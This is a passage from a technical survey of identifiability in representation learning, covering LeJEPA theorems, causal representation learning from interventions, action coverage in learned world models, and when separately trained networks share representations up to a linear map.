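with equality only if w₁ = 1. For ρ = 0.9, a linear coordinate has correlation 0.9, while one with a tenth of its variance in degree 2 has 0.891. The spiral does far worse. Only about 1% of its variance is linear and the rest has degree three or higher, so its correlation is at most about 0.73. Its output is perfectly Gaussian, so the Gaussian constraint cannot exclude it, but the alignment loss does.

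It follows that L(h) ≥ 2(1 − ρ)N, with equality exactly when h(z) = Qz for an orthogonal matrix Q. Every optimal encoder therefore recovers the true latent variables up to a rotation or reflection, and the learned coordinates follow the same random walk as the true ones. In Nelson and colleagues' terminology, this is structural identifiability up to the orthogonal group. The proof does not require h to be smooth or even invertible. Klindt and colleagues checked the reasoning for this and their other theorems in the proof assistant Lean, taking standard background results as axioms.

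Under the converse theorem, if a world meets the three assumptions and every optimal encoder with uncorrelated, unit-variance coordinates is linear, the latent variables must be Gaussian. In continuous time, the function φ of a latent variable that correlates best with its own later value satisfies φ″ + (log p)′φ′ = −cφ, where p is the variable's density and c is a positive constant. If φ(z) = z, then φ″ = 0 and the equation becomes (log p)′ = −cz, which only a Gaussian centred at zero satisfies. For other distributions, the best function is still always increasing or always decreasing, but curved.

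LeJEPA's full constraint requires the encoder's output to be Gaussian. If that output is Qz, a rotation of the latent variables z, then z must be Gaussian too, because undoing a rotation preserves Gaussianity. With any other latent variables, an encoder that satisfies the constraint exactly cannot be linear.

### What happens when training is imperfect

Real encoders only approach the optimum. Let δ be the amount by which the alignment loss exceeds that of a linear encoder with the same total variance, and let ε measure how far the representation's covariance matrix is from the identity. With D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)), some orthogonal matrix Q satisfies

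E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)².

For ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, D is 0.01/0.18, or about 0.056. The second term is 0.066², about 0.004, so the bound is about 0.06. It applies to the squared error summed over all coordinates. Two joint angles have a total variance of 2, so the error is at most 3% of that variance. Setting ε to zero would only lower the bound to 0.059, so nearly all of the bound comes from imperfect alignment.

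The bound is much weaker when the views are almost identical, because linear and quadratic functions then have nearly equal correlations. With ρ = 0.99 and the same δ and ε, it rises to about 0.77. The bound is also hard to apply to photographs because δ depends on ρ, a property of the hidden variables, although ε can be computed from the representation.

### Gaussian variables and the speed of change

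Gaussian sources are the case in which LeJEPA works and the one case in which linear ICA fails. Linear ICA must find the individual axes from isolated observations, while LeJEPA uses pairs of views to undo a nonlinear mixing function. Gaussian variables help LeJEPA because, of all their functions, the linear ones correlate best between views. But LeJEPA still leaves an unknown rotation, the same ambiguity that defeats linear ICA. Applying linear ICA to the learned representation would not remove it, because the representation is Gaussian.

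Differences in how fast latent variables change could in principle separate them. Henning Sprekeler and colleagues proved in 2014 that if each one changes at a different rate, one can extract the slowest, remove all functions of it, and repeat. This determines each variable up to an increasing or decreasing function, but errors accumulate, and the method works for only about six variables.

LeJEPA learns all coordinates at once, which causes problems when some variables change much faster than others. Suppose the shoulder angle has a correlation of 0.99 between views and the elbow angle 0.9. The quadratic function of the shoulder angle then has a correlation of 0.99², or about 0.98, which is higher than the elbow's. An encoder with two uncorrelated coordinates would do best by storing the shoulder angle in one and its square in the other, leaving out the elbow. Klindt and colleagues observed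 this replacement in an experiment. To prevent it, the variables must be similar enough in speed that the fastest changes less than twice as fast as the slowest, measured by the logarithm of the correlation ρ between views.

Like the assumptions about mixing functions, the assumption that latent variables are Gaussian can't be confirmed from observations. Klindt and colleagues argue that variables relevant to a task are often sums of many small influences, and that such sums tend towards a Gaussian distribution. That is plausible for some quantities, but an object's category is discrete and a joint with a hard stop has a bounded range.

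### Experiments with artificial data

When the latent variables were Gaussian, training recovered them very accurately. In two dimensions, LeJEPA undid all four nonlinear mixing functions that Klindt and colleagues tried, including the spiral. However, giving the Gaussianity term half the weight in the two-part loss destroyed the representation.

They then increased the number of latent variables from 2 to 4,096. A linear readout recovered the variables with an R² above 0.999 for up to 2,048 variables. At 4,096, R² fell to 0.66 with batches of 256 examples, since a batch smaller than the number of coordinates cannot show whether they are all uncorrelated. Increasing the batch size to 1,024 restored R² to 0.9994. The encoder in these tests had the same architecture as the inverse of the mixing function, and every training step used fresh data. The experiment shows that optimisation can find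 the solution in high dimensions under favourable conditions, but an encoder for real images does not have these advantages.

The cleanest test of the converse theorem varies only the latent distribution. Klindt and colleagues changed its shape from heavy-tailed through Gaussian to nearly uniform, and recovery peaked at the Gaussian for LeJEPA and two related objectives. Heavy tails reduced recovery less for LeJEPA than for an objective that only makes the coordinates uncorrelated, so moderate departures from a Gaussian do not necessarily prevent recovery in practice.

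The theorems also assume that the representation has exactly as many coordinates as the world has latent variables. When the world had eight latent variables and the encoder had fewer coordinates, the encoder kept as many dimensions of the latent space as it had coordinates and dropped the rest. With more than eight coordinates, recovery stayed high. In a two-variable world with the spiral, however, the extra coordinates encoded nonlinear functions of the latent variables. A linear readout could still recover the variables, but much of the representation was no longer linear in them.

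### One arm, two kinds of motion

The arm experiment described at the start used the Reacher simulation. The R² of 0.95 with random-walk data required highly correlated views, and it fell to 0.67 when the correlation ρ between views was 0.3. With data from the trained policy, the R² for predicting the representation from the joint angles did not exceed 0.5 at any interval between paired frames.

The opposite direction, reading the angles from the representation, is closer to what a probe does, and the results are better. R² was 0.80 for the shoulder and 0.78 for the second joint with frames eight steps apart, but 0.71 and about zero with consecutive frames. Consecutive frames are so similar that the encoder learns little from aligning them, while frames far apart reflect the uneven way the policy uses the joints.

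The policy data violate several assumptions at once. The angles are not Gaussian, and the second joint changes faster than the shoulder. In about 14% of poses, the shoulder has turned past half a circle, after which the same image corresponds to two different recorded angles. Klindt and colleagues also tested every encoder on Gaussian poses, so the encoders trained on policy data were tested on poses that the policy rarely visited. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the loss comes from non-Gaussian angles alone.

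Klindt and colleagues therefore recommend collecting training data through exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions. Competent agents rarely explore this way because they pursue goals and return to the same few situations. So the guarantee may not cover an encoder trained on an agent's own experience, even if the environment is simple.

For natural photographs, Klindt and colleagues instead tested whether linear probes could detect human-annotated factors such as pose, colour and background. LeJEPA averaged 67.7% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. DINO and iBOT, trained on the same images, averaged 58.9% and 62.8%. These results fit the theory, but the annotators chose the factors, which may not be the variables that generated the images.

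### Planning in rotated coordinates

Klindt and colleagues' planning theorem gives a condition under which an unknown rotation does not affect planning. Suppose h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection, and a planner chooses actions to minimise a total cost. If no rotation or reflection of the state changes the cost, planning in the learned coordinates gives the same best actions and the same minimum cost as planning in the true ones. This is because any sequence of actions produces a learned trajectory that is a rotated or reflected copy of the true one, so the two have the same cost at every step.

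The main application is reaching a goal. Given a picture of the desired pose z*, the encoder outputs Qz*. Since ‖Qz − Qz*‖ = ‖z − z*‖, the planner can minimise the distance to the desired pose without knowing which coordinate represents the elbow.

A penalty on one named joint does not transfer to the learned coordinates. Suppose an engineer penalises z₂² to keep the elbow straight, but the learned coordinates are (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2. If the engineer takes the second learned coordinate for the elbow, the planner will penalise (z₁ + z₂)²/2. At the pose (1, −1) the elbow is a radian from straight, yet this penalty is zero. With a few labelled poses, which the theorem does not supply, the engineer could work out Q and rewrite the penalty in the learned coordinates.

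The condition is very restrictive if read strictly. If a function depends on the pose alone and no rotation or reflection changes it, it can depend only on the pose's distance from the average. Goal-reaching meets the condition because the goal rotates along with the pose. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) calls the condition strong. Klindt and colleagues also count quadratic costs whose weights an engineer sets in the learned coordinates, but they acknowledge that these correspond to different weights in the true coordinates, so the plan is optimal for a cost the engineer may not have intended.

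The theorem also assumes a correct model of how actions change the learned state, which an encoder alone does not provide. The accompanying experiment does not need such a model because it involves no actions. Klindt and colleagues drew straight lines between the representations of 30 pairs of start and goal images and found the stored image nearest to each point on the line. The resulting paths through joint space were about as short as those from the true angles when the encoder was trained on random-walk data, but longer when it was trained on policy data.

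### How much data recovery takes

Klindt and colleagues' error bound allows for an imperfect encoder, but it does not give the number of examples needed to make δ and ε small. Their high-dimensional experiments give a rough idea. Recovery stayed low at first and then rose abruptly, with R² passing 0.9 after a median of 500 steps for 2 latent variables, 1,500 for 16 and 1,000 for 2,048. At 256 pairs per step, this took between about 130,000 and 380,000 pairs, and the number of pairs did not grow steadily with the number of variables. The matched encoder probably helped a lot.

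Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derives a sample size for contrastive learning with an observed condition u. It builds on a 2022 analysis by Qi Lyu and Xiao Fu, which gave the first such guarantee. With d latent variables, the number of samples should grow in proportion to

(d + log(1/q)) / (e²Δ).

Here e is the error, defined as one minus the average correlation between true and recovered variables, and q is the allowed probability of failure. Δ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the latent distributions of any two conditions. Halving the error would take four times as many samples, and doubling the number of latent variables would take about twice as many.

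The formula is doubtful because it treats a positive Δ as enough for identifiability. In the sessions where both joints' variances change by the same factor, Δ is positive, yet no amount of data recovers the joints. A guarantee would need a condition like the invertible matrix in Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem. The argument that no method can use fewer samples is also weak. It considers a family of problems that share one mixing function and differ only in the signs of the latent variables' means, so the inverse of that function solves all of them. The accuracy measure also ignores signs.

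Jiang's experiments do not support the predicted effect of sample size either. In theory, the error should fall in proportion to n^(−0.5), where n is the number of samples, so a thousand times more data would reduce it about 32-fold. The best of 15 configurations had a measured exponent of −0.0014, so the same increase in data would reduce the error by about 1%. Jiang attributes the gap to imperfect optimisation.

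## Using actions and interventions

The extra information in the previous section came from changes that happened on their own. A learner can find out more when someone changes the world deliberately. An intervention alters one latent variable's mechanism, the rule that sets its value from its causes, and leaves the other mechanisms alone. Any difference between the data before and after the intervention must then come from the change to that variable.

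Actions and interventions help most when latent variables influence one another, because a search for independent coordinates then rests on a false assumption. Causal representation learning is the attempt to recover such variables from observations like images, along with a graph of which variables directly influence which.

### What an intervention reveals

In the earlier example of the arm with two tilt sensors, the upper-arm sensor reads z₁ and the forearm sensor reads z₁ + z₂. If a controller tries to keep the forearm level by bending the elbow to offset the shoulder's rotation, then z₂ = −z₁ + ε, where the error ε is independent of z₁. The forearm sensor then reads ε, so the two readings are independent. A learner looking for independent variables would find the tilts of the two segments instead of the two joint angles.

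If the shoulder swings more widely, the upper-arm reading varies more and the forearm reading behaves as before, which fits both accounts. But suppose an engineer disconnects the controller and moves the elbow at random. The forearm reading now follows the upper arm. If the joint angles are the true variables, the engineer has cut the elbow off from the shoulder. If the segment directions are the true variables, the engineer has created a new dependence between them, which can't result from cutting a variable off from its causes.

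This argument requires the learner to know what kind of intervention took place. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds. A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its direct causes. A perfect intervention removes that dependence but lets the variable keep varying, and a do-intervention fixes the variable at a constant. If the learner knows only that the intervention was soft, a blend such as z₂ + 3z₁ explains the data as well as the elbow angle does, because a soft intervention may change how the blend depends on z₁.

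### One intervention per latent variable

Squires and colleagues assume that the latent variables influence each other linearly and that the observations are a linear function of them, the same function in every dataset. The learner has one dataset without interventions and one for each latent variable, with a perfect intervention on that variable alone. Once a convention fixes the units, these data determine the variables and their graph, except for reorderings that keep causes ahead of effects. With soft interventions, the learner can determine only which variables are upstream of which. In the worst case, leaving out even one variable's intervention makes different models indistinguishable.

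The proof compares the inverse covariance matrices of the observations. Each matrix is a sum with one term per mechanism, so an intervention changes only one term. The change has rank one if the target has no latent causes, as with the shoulder, and rank two if it has any, as with the elbow. The learner can therefore find the variables at the top of the graph first and work downwards, even if the target of each intervention is unlabelled.

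*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) allows the mixing function to be a polynomial of known degree and makes no assumption about the graph. The paper first shows that a learner with a polynomial decoder of the same degree recovers the latent variables up to a linear map and a shift. For example, with one latent variable z, a learned estimate ẑ and degree 2, the true and learned decoders can agree only if ẑ and ẑ² are both polynomials in z of degree at most 2. If ẑ had degree 2, ẑ² would have degree 4, so ẑ must be linear in z.

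A do-intervention then separates the variables. Suppose someone clamps the elbow while the shoulder keeps moving, and the learner requires one of its coordinates to stay constant on those images. That coordinate is a weighted sum of the two angles plus a constant. Since the shoulder angle still varies, the weight on it must be zero, so the coordinate is the elbow angle up to shift and scale.

The polynomial assumption is the weak point, because an image of an arm depends on sines and cosines of the angles, which no polynomial matches exactly. Polynomials, like piecewise linear functions, can also come arbitrarily close to the spiral over a limited range. For general smooth mixing functions, Ahuja and colleagues need datasets in which each variable is clamped at many different values, and they recover that variable only approximately and up to an invertible function.

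*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) drops the restrictions on form. The mixing function can be any smooth invertible function, and the causal mechanisms can be nonlinear. The result holds for any known number of latent variables, but it requires two different perfect interventions on each one, and the learner must know which pairs of datasets come from interventions on the same variable.

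Suppose two interventions draw the elbow angle z₂ from Gaussians with variance 1, one with mean 0 and the other with mean 1. When we divide an image's probability density in the second dataset by its density in the first, the mixing function cancels, as in Khemakhem and colleagues' proof, and so does the shoulder's mechanism. The logarithm of this ratio is z₂ − ½, which depends only on the elbow. Any learned model that fits both datasets must reproduce the ratio using only one of its own coordinates.

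But the two Gaussians are unknown, so the learner can't convert the ratio into an angle. It can recover each latent variable only up to a separate invertible function, and it can't determine the variables' order. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that no further interventions can remove this ambiguity, because every relabelled model has an equally targeted intervention that produces the same observations. The strength of each causal influence, measured by how much the distribution changes when the influence is cut, is the same in all these models. The learner can therefore work out how strongly the shoulder influences the elbow, but not what angle an intervention would produce.

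With exactly two latent variables, one perfect intervention on each is enough to identify them if there is also a dataset without interventions. The result also requires a condition that rules out coincidences between the original and altered mechanisms. In most of 50 simulated worlds of this kind, the model with the correct graph and intervention targets fitted new data best.

### Fewer and messier interventions

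Experiments outside simulators are rarely this clean. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) notes that geneticists commonly use soft interventions, such as RNA interference, and that researchers usually cannot know which hidden variables an intervention targets. The paper's theorem allows soft interventions on several unknown variables at once. It assumes that each latent variable is a nonlinear function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, and that the mechanisms change in sufficiently varied ways across environments. Even for two linked variables, it requires at least eight environments.

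These data determine the whole graph, but each variable may stay mixed with its "surrounding parents", the direct causes that also directly influence all of its effects. In the two-joint arm, the elbow has no effects, so the shoulder counts as a surrounding parent and the learned elbow coordinate can still depend partly on the shoulder. If the elbow also drove a wrist that the shoulder didn't influence directly, the learner could separate the elbow from the shoulder, but the wrist could stay mixed with the elbow.

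Intervening on several variables at once can also reduce the number of datasets needed. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove that in the linear case the number of interventions need only grow with the logarithm of the number of latent variables. Each intervention holds several variables fixed. For every pair of variables, some intervention must include the first without the second, and another must include the second without the first. Six interventions are enough for 20 latent variables, because there are 20 ways to choose three interventions out of six and each variable can be assigned a different three. The learner doesn't need to know which variables each intervention targets, but it needs data at two noise levels, and the ratio between the levels must differ from one variable to the next.

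| Result | Mixing function | Interventions | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | One perfect intervention per variable | Order, within the limits set by the graph |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | One do-intervention per variable | Order, shift and scale |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any smooth invertible function | Two perfect interventions per variable, in known pairs | Order and a separate function of each variable |
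| Ng and colleagues | Any smooth invertible function | Many varied environments with unknown targets | Order, and mixing with surrounding parents |
| Lee and colleagues | Linear | About log d for d variables, with unknown targets | Order and scale |

Other work covers the linear case. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) shows that one perfect intervention per variable is enough for identifiability, even with more latent than observed variables, if the noise is not Gaussian. According to *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025), soft interventions on several unknown variables still leave each variable mixed with its ancestors.

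### An agent that records its actions

An agent intervenes whenever it acts, and it has a record of what it did. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, ask when such a record determines both the latent state and the effect of actions on it. They extend the theory of LeJEPA, which covers passive pairs of views, to a world with d latent variables that obeys

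z′ = Az + Ba + ξ.

Here a is the action, A and B are matrices, and ξ is independent Gaussian noise. The state is a standard Gaussian at every step, and the agent's policy makes states and actions jointly Gaussian. An unknown invertible function turns each state into an observation. The learner trains an encoder and a predictor F̂ to minimise E‖h(z′) − F̂(h(z), a)‖², while keeping h(z) a standard Gaussian.

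Two quantities decide whether this works. The representation margin concerns the matrix R, the covariance of Az + Ba. Its eigenvalues give the share of the next state's variance that the present state and action predict, in the most predictable direction, the least predictable one and those between. The margin is

γ = λ_min − λ_max²,

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. If it is positive, even the least predictable direction of the state is more predictable than any nonlinear function of the state. This is the counterpart of the LeJEPA condition that no variable may change more than twice as fast as another.

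The transition margin, τ, measures how much the agent explores. It is the variance that remains in the action once the state is known, taken in the direction of action space where that variance is smallest. If the state fully determines the action, τ is zero.

The theorem states that if both margins are positive, every optimal encoder and predictor satisfy

h(z) = Qz and F̂(y, a) = QAQᵀy + QBa

for a single rotation or reflection Q. The learner recovers the state and the effects of actions in the same rotated coordinates, and the formula holds for every action, including those the agent rarely takes.

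The proof follows the argument for LeJEPA. For a given encoder, the best predictor outputs the average next representation, so minimising the loss means maximising the predictable variance. The encoder's output can be split into a linear part and a higher-degree part. Let w be the variance of the linear part, out of a total of d. The linear part contributes at most tr(R) − λ_min(d − w) to the predictable variance, where tr(R) is the sum of the eigenvalues. The higher-degree part contributes at most λ_max²(d − w), so the total is at most tr(R) − γ(d − w). A rotation of the state achieves tr(R), so when γ is positive an optimal encoder must have w = d and be linear, and the Gaussian constraint then makes it a rotation or reflection. If τ is also positive, every combination of state and action has some chance of occurring, so a continuous predictor that is right on the agent's data is right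 everywhere.

When training is imperfect, the encoder's error is at most a constant times its excess loss divided by γ. The constant is unspecified, so the bound shows how the error scales but not how large it can be.

### A policy that always chooses a = kz

The transition margin matters even when the learner has recovered the state perfectly. For example, suppose a single joint has angle z that obeys z′ = 0.9z + 0.5a + ξ, and the policy always chooses a = −0.4z. On the policy's own data, the next angle is 0.7z plus noise. With one latent variable, the representation margin is 0.49 − 0.49², or about 0.25, so the theory guarantees that the encoder recovers the angle up to its sign. But because the action is a fixed multiple of the angle, the learner can't separate their effects on the next angle using this data.

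Any model with z′ = α̂z + β̂a fits as well as the true model if α̂ − 0.4β̂ = 0.7. The table compares three such models at z = 1, where the policy gives a = −0.4.

| Model | Predicted angle after a = −0.4 | Predicted angle after a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9z + 0.5a (true) | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.7z (the action does nothing) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.5z − 0.5a (the action works backwards) | 0.7 | 0 |

All three models predict the policy's data as accurately as the noise allows, and no amount of data from the same policy would distinguish them. A planner that used the third model to move the joint from 1 to 0 would choose a = 1, which would move it to 1.4 instead. With data from a second policy, a = −0.8z, the next angle is 0.5z plus noise, and comparing the two policies gives the true effect of the action, (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.4) = 0.5.

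Random exploration also solves the problem in principle, but a little exploration gives only a weak signal. If the policy adds noise with standard deviation σ to its action, the model in which actions do nothing has an extra squared error of 0.25σ². For σ = 0.1 that is 0.0025, about half a percent of the unavoidable error, and a training run could easily stop before removing it. If another agent's actions varied around the policy's usual choice with variance 1, the same model's extra error would be 0.25, a hundred times larger. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, for any small error on the policy's data, some predictor has that error there and an error 1/τ times larger on actions with unit variance around the policy's usual choice. They don't show that training tends to find such predictors.

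### Experiments on action coverage

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory in simulated worlds with two latent variables, two action variables and four nonlinear mixing functions, one of them a distorted spiral. They used 100,000 transitions in each training run and repeated every setting five times.

In the first experiment, actions were fully random. One eigenvalue of R was fixed at 0.6 and the other was raised from 0.1 to 0.6, which moved the representation margin from −0.26 to 0.24. Errors in both the state and the transitions fell smoothly as the margin rose through zero, with no sudden failure on the negative side, so a positive margin is sufficient for recovery but apparently not necessary.

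The second experiment varied the exploration noise σ from 0 to 1 while holding the overall spread of actions constant and keeping the representation margin between 0.118 and 0.140. Without exploration, the models predicted the policy's own transitions accurately but made large errors on actions drawn independently of the state with standard deviation 2. Those data determined only A + BK, where K is the matrix that turns states into actions, just as the data in the one-joint example determined only 0.7. More exploration reduced both the error in A and the error in B.

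A planner then used each model to choose among 210 sequences of six identical actions, with 180 reachable states as goals. With the true dynamics, the planner would have reached every goal exactly. With the learned models, it missed by a wide margin when exploration was low and almost never did when exploration was high. These worlds closely match the theorem's assumptions, including linear dynamics and observations that reveal the whole state, so the results confirm the mechanism but don't show how often it causes problems elsewhere.

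In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) found a similar gap between task success and model accuracy in established systems. They trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simple control tasks and tested the learned dynamics on sequences of random actions. Their measure, latent rollout consistency, is the share of variance in later representations that the model predicts from the start of a sequence. One task was to swing up a pole on a cart and balance it. On this task, a version of TD-MPC2 that received one image and the true velocities earned a reward of 865, close to the 878 earned by a version that received the full physical state. The image-based version's consistency was 79.5% after ten steps but only 5.0% after thirty.

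Poor action coverage can't be the main reason, since TD-MPC2 with the full state scored 97.4% after ten steps on the same kind of test. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point instead to the difficulty of inferring velocity from images and undoing a nonlinear mixing function. When they passed the full state through invertible layers before giving it to LeWM, the controller solved the task with one layer and failed with two or three, even though the layers removed no information. When they removed TD-MPC2's task-trained components and planned with its dynamics alone, its reward on two of the image-based tasks dropped sharply, because those components had been compensating for a faulty model.

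### Learning from passive recordings

Much of the data used to train large models doesn't record interventions. A video shows what happened but not the motor commands behind it, and a text corpus doesn't contain the replies a different sentence would have received. A predictor trained only on states learns the average effect of the actions that the recorded people or machines tended to take.

Adding action labels afterwards doesn't always help. Kori and Russo list conditions under which a prediction given an action is also a prediction of what would happen if someone imposed that action. Every action must have some chance of occurring in every state, which isn't true under the policy a = kz. The action and the outcome must also have no hidden common cause. In dashboard footage, for example, hard braking may predict collisions because drivers brake when they see danger outside the camera's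 view. A model could learn this association perfectly and wrongly predict that imposing hard braking would cause crashes.

Passive data can still help to identify the state, as the results on paired views and differing sessions showed. In the linear-Gaussian world, the state is identifiable whenever the representation margin is positive, even if the policy never explores. One plausible approach is therefore to learn the state from passive recordings and the effects of actions from a smaller set of deliberate experiments. Those experiments would have to vary every direction of action that a planner might later use.

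### Inputs and prediction targets

Even when the set of actions is rich, a model's representation leaves out a variable that has no effect on what the model must predict. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *What Can Latent World Models Know*, using a simulated robot finger that pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. They used joint-embedding predictors with about five million parameters and varied which sensors each model received and which it had to predict.

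A linear probe could not recover stiffness from a model that received touch readings but predicted only its own future representations (R² of −0.01, where 0 is no better than guessing the average). R² rose to 0.43 when the model had to predict touch without receiving it, and to 0.50 when it both received and predicted touch. A network trained directly on the sensor data to estimate stiffness reached 0.78, so the sensor data contained information about stiffness. Stiffness changes the peak force of a contact but hardly changes an object's later motion, so a model trained to predict motion gains almost nothing by representing it.

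How well a probe recovers a variable does not show whether the model uses it correctly. Tan and colleagues trained one model with extra targets that made drag almost perfectly readable while objects were gliding, but it predicted that objects would glide further when drag was higher, the opposite of the true effect. A model trained without those targets had a weaker drag readout, but its forecasts depended on drag almost exactly as in the true physics.

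The choice of inputs and targets also mattered in recordings from real robots. When force was both an input and a target, a linear probe recovered the current force on new tasks with an R² of 0.88, compared with −0.16 when force was only an input. A probe on an untrained network with the same inputs reached 0.91, so training on visual targets alone had made the force unreadable to a linear probe.

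## Whether separately trained networks learn the same representation

Agreement between training runs is the only kind of identifiability that researchers can test directly on real networks. For one large family of models, two networks with identical outputs provably have last layers that agree up to a linear map. Real networks never have identical outputs, though, and the guarantee no longer holds when the outputs differ slightly.

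### Models that score outputs with an inner product

Language models, image classifiers and many contrastive learners end in the same way. The network turns an input x into a vector f(x) of M numbers, assigns another vector g(y) to each possible output y, and sets

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. In a language model, x is the text so far, y is the next token (a word or part of a word), and f(x) is the last layer's representation.

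Suppose a second model, with functions f̂ and ĝ, gives the same probabilities for every input. Roeder and colleagues compare the probabilities of two outputs, a and b. The sum cancels in their ratio, and taking logarithms gives

(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (ĝ(a) − ĝ(b))·f̂(x).

We choose M pairs of outputs and put the difference vectors into the columns of two matrices, L and L̂. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L̂ᵀf̂(x). If both matrices are invertible, f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L̂ᵀf̂(x). The matrix in front of f̂(x) is the same for every input, so one linear map converts the second representation into the first.

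Roeder and colleagues call the existence of M suitable pairs the diversity condition. It requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2 has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 numbers in its last layer, but a classifier with 512 numbers in that layer and only ten classes has too few.

The proof also shows that the last layer's representation, f(x), is a linear transformation of the log odds between outputs, because Lᵀf(x) is a list of those log odds. Suppose a network predicts from images of the robot arm whether a commentator will next say "bend", "straighten" or "stop". Let u be the log odds of "bend" against "stop", and v those of "straighten" against "stop". If the three words have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the representation is (u, v). If they have (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0), it is ((u + v)/2, (u − v)/2). Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's warning about quantities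 that are easy to compute from a network's output therefore applies to anything a linear probe finds in this layer.

### Linear patterns that equivalent models share

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) drop the diversity condition and let the two models have representations of different sizes. They prove that two models give the same probabilities exactly when the parts of their representations that affect the output are linearly related. For example, if f(x) consists of three numbers but the output vectors all lie in a plane, the component of f(x) perpendicular to the plane never affects the output, so it can be any function of the text.

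This result determines which linear patterns found in language models are reproducible. In many models, g("easy") − g("easiest") is roughly parallel to g("lucky") − g("luckiest"). If the two differences were exactly parallel, the log odds of "easy" against "easiest" would be a fixed multiple of those of "lucky" against "luckiest", whatever the preceding text. Every model with the same output probabilities would have this relationship, but its difference vectors would need to be parallel only within the part of the space that affects the output.

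In some models, appending a question to a text, such as "Is the text written in English?", transforms the text's representation by a fixed linear map plus a constant, at least in the directions relevant to the answer. A linear probe on the representation of the text alone can then predict the model's answer. Marconato and colleagues prove that if all the directions involved affect the output, either every model that assigns the same probabilities has this property or none does.

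A linear map keeps parallel vectors parallel but can change lengths and angles. The cosine similarity of two words' vectors, a common measure of how related the words are, can therefore differ between models with identical outputs. The patterns that models share may also be meaningless. Marconato and colleagues point out that strings of random characters could have parallel difference vectors too, if their probabilities had the right symmetry.

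### When outputs are only nearly the same

The formula for p(y | x) gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, but many sequences never occur in real text. No model of this kind can match the true distribution exactly, so even very good models may differ slightly in their outputs.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that networks can differ slightly in their outputs but greatly in their representations. It measures the difference in output by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which training with the usual cross-entropy loss also reduces. KL divergence weights each output by its probability, so rare outputs barely affect it. But the representation depends on log odds, and those of rare outputs matter as much as any others.

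For example, suppose two image classifiers both give "cat" a probability of 0.999. One gives "dog" 0.0009 and "truck" 0.0001, and the other swaps these two numbers. The divergence between them is only about 0.0018, but the log odds of "dog" against "truck" are 2.2 in one and −2.2 in the other. If the probabilities of "dog" and "truck" both shrink a thousandfold in each classifier, with "cat" taking up the difference, the divergence also falls a thousandfold but the log odds stay the same.

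Nielsen and colleagues' proof uses this effect. In their first model, every label's vector has length ρ, and each input's representation is closest in direction to its own label's vector. The second model permutes the label vectors and moves each cluster of input representations with its label. As ρ grows, both models assign probabilities approaching 1 to the same labels, so the divergence tends to zero. But no linear map can reproduce the rearrangement of the clusters. In a simulated pair of models, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related representations, never exceeded 0.001.

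Two classifiers can therefore both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training loss and still have representations that no linear map connects. Roeder and colleagues' theorem applies only to models with exactly the same distribution, so it gives no guarantee when the distributions are only close.

Nielsen and colleagues found a milder version of this in real classifiers. They trained networks with only two numbers in the last layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the average canonical correlation was 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the two models also gave different probabilities, with a divergence of about 1.1. The two-dimensional last layer also forced the ten clusters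 into some order around a circle. In nine dimensions, ten clusters can all be equally far apart, and a rotation or reflection can then undo any reordering. Language models have far more tokens than dimensions, so their tokens can't all be equally far apart.

Closeness under a stricter measure does guarantee similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance that compares suitably scaled log probabilities, including those of rare labels, and takes the worst case. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between two M-dimensional representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below 0.25 for two dimensions, or below about 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. The distance between the two CIFAR-10 models was 1.55, which is too large for the bound to be informative. On an artificial task, wider networks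 were closer by this measure and had more similar representations, so large networks may agree more than the theorem can guarantee.

### Earlier layers

These results cover only the last layer, while much of what researchers look for is in earlier ones. Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers, using their definition of identifiability with a tolerance ε. The tolerance limits the mismatch on essentially every input, not just the average mismatch.

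Split a network at the layer of interest, so that f computes the layer and g turns it into the output. Suppose every optimal run has the same output, and g changes the distance between nearby points by a factor of at most 1 + L in either direction. Two runs' representations then match, after a rotation or reflection and a shift, to within

ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where Δ is the largest distance between two representations and c depends only on the number of dimensions.

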